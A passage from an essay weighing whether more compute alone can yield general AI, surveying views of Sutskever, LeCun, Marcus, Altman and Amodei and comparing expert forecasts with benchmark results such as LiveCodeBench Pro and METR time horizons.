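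Sutskever accepts that evolution explains why people learn to see and move so quickly, but not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, since both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better learning method. This is a good argument against built-in knowledge of programming, but it doesn't rule out older abilities that programmers reuse, such as planning or following a sequence of steps.

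Sutskever thinks intelligence is a software problem, and that what's missing is better learning methods. He did mention that hardware might be a problem too, because neurons may do more computation than we think.

Sutskever also argued that finding the missing method doesn't require the biggest computer. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He still thought his company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, had enough compute to show that its ideas worked. He wouldn't explain those ideas in public, so outsiders can't judge them.

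Yann LeCun said in early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. He argues largely from the amount of data children take in through their eyes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. LeCun therefore thinks text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world. He wants networks that learn from video and from acting, and that predict a simplified description of what will happen instead of every pixel. He has since left Meta to start a company to work on this. His view also supports the programming claim, though training on that much video would take a great deal of compute.

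In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws describe how well networks predict words, not how well they understand them, and that reliable reasoning requires symbolic methods alongside neural networks. Models have improved enormously since then. In 2025 Marcus argued that this partly proved him right, because some of the best results came from models that could write and run ordinary computer code. He has a point, since ordinary programs do exact arithmetic more reliably than neural networks. But a neural network still writes the code, and it learned to do so through the kind of training he had expected to stall.

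### Why the laboratories keep scaling

In February 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". The same post, *Three Observations*, gave a rule close to the hardware claim. It said that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, or

*intelligence ≈ k × log10(resources)*

where *k* is a constant. Every tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence. If one step costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. Altman stressed that the gains were continuous and predictable, but a sceptic could use the same formula to argue that they will soon become unaffordable. Altman also wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which is much faster than chips improve, so a lot of that fall must come from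 software. He counted data as one of the resources too.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a more explicit theory. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he said he still believed in what he had called the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis in 2017. He thinks clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, an opinion close to Sutton's. The ingredients include raw compute, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as the network grows. Only compute is a matter of hardware, and even that depends on the program using the machine well. Amodei thinks people already have nearly all of the program, so he rejects the understanding claim and most of the programming claim, but he doesn't hold the hardware claim either.

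Fortune observes that optimistic predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers. Sutskever and LeCun also have a financial interest, since their companies depend on other methods being better. These interests are a reason to compare what experts predict with what happens, though they don't make the experts' arguments wrong.

### How expert forecasts turned out

Most people who answered the AAAI questions in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter Rodney Brooks chaired, wanted the field to keep a record of predictions and check it regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests).

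*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. That works out to about 6 percent for 2026 if the chance is the same every year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may already have met the condition, depending on what mathematicians decide. A success this early would be mildly surprising given the forecast, but it wouldn't show that 60 percent was wrong.

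In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score by any AI model on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier work had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

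A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would still get five or more out of 15 right about 5 percent of the time, and several companies were trying, which made a lucky result more likely. The forecast was too low, but five solved problems are too few to show precisely by how much.

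The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, also look low. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

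The median expert also gave an even chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as METR's 50 percent measure had since 2023, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. So the experts either expected a severe slowdown, which is possible if compute grows more slowly, or did not extrapolate the trend.

Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and Epoch AI thought some respondents had ignored existing trends there too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated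 companies' revenue growth. So people who follow benchmarks closely can predict them quite well a year ahead.

Sceptics have also been wrong about specific events. Live Science reported in 2025 that some respondents to an AAAI survey saw the fact that GPT-5 had not been released as a sign that scaling was in trouble. OpenAI released it that August.

### Why low forecasts don't show that hardware is enough

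A forecaster can underestimate progress by expecting too little new compute, too little improvement in software, or too small an effect from either. Suppose someone expects compute to grow fourfold and software efficiency twofold, for a combined gain of eightfold. If compute does grow fourfold but software efficiency grows sixfold, the actual gain is 24-fold, three times the forecast, even though the forecast was right about hardware.

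Something like this probably happened with LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, and contest problems have the checkable answers that its training requires. That training and practice on similar problems may have contributed a lot to its score. Sutskever could cite the model as an example of his first student, since he used programming contests to illustrate narrow practice.

The surprises are better evidence against anyone who thought progress had nearly stopped. They don't refute the 76 percent, who were answering whether current approaches would eventually reach general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 2050 as the date for general intelligence, if it arrives this century. The definition is demanding: an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical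 job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date doesn't show what the expert thinks is missing, because 24 years would be long enough to build much bigger computers, invent new methods or do both.

A survey could separate these opinions by asking whether today's methods would reach general intelligence with 1,000 times more compute and data, whether better methods could do it on today's machines, and whether people would need a theory of intelligence to find those methods. The AAAI question combined parts of the first two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in 2026 by asking its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.
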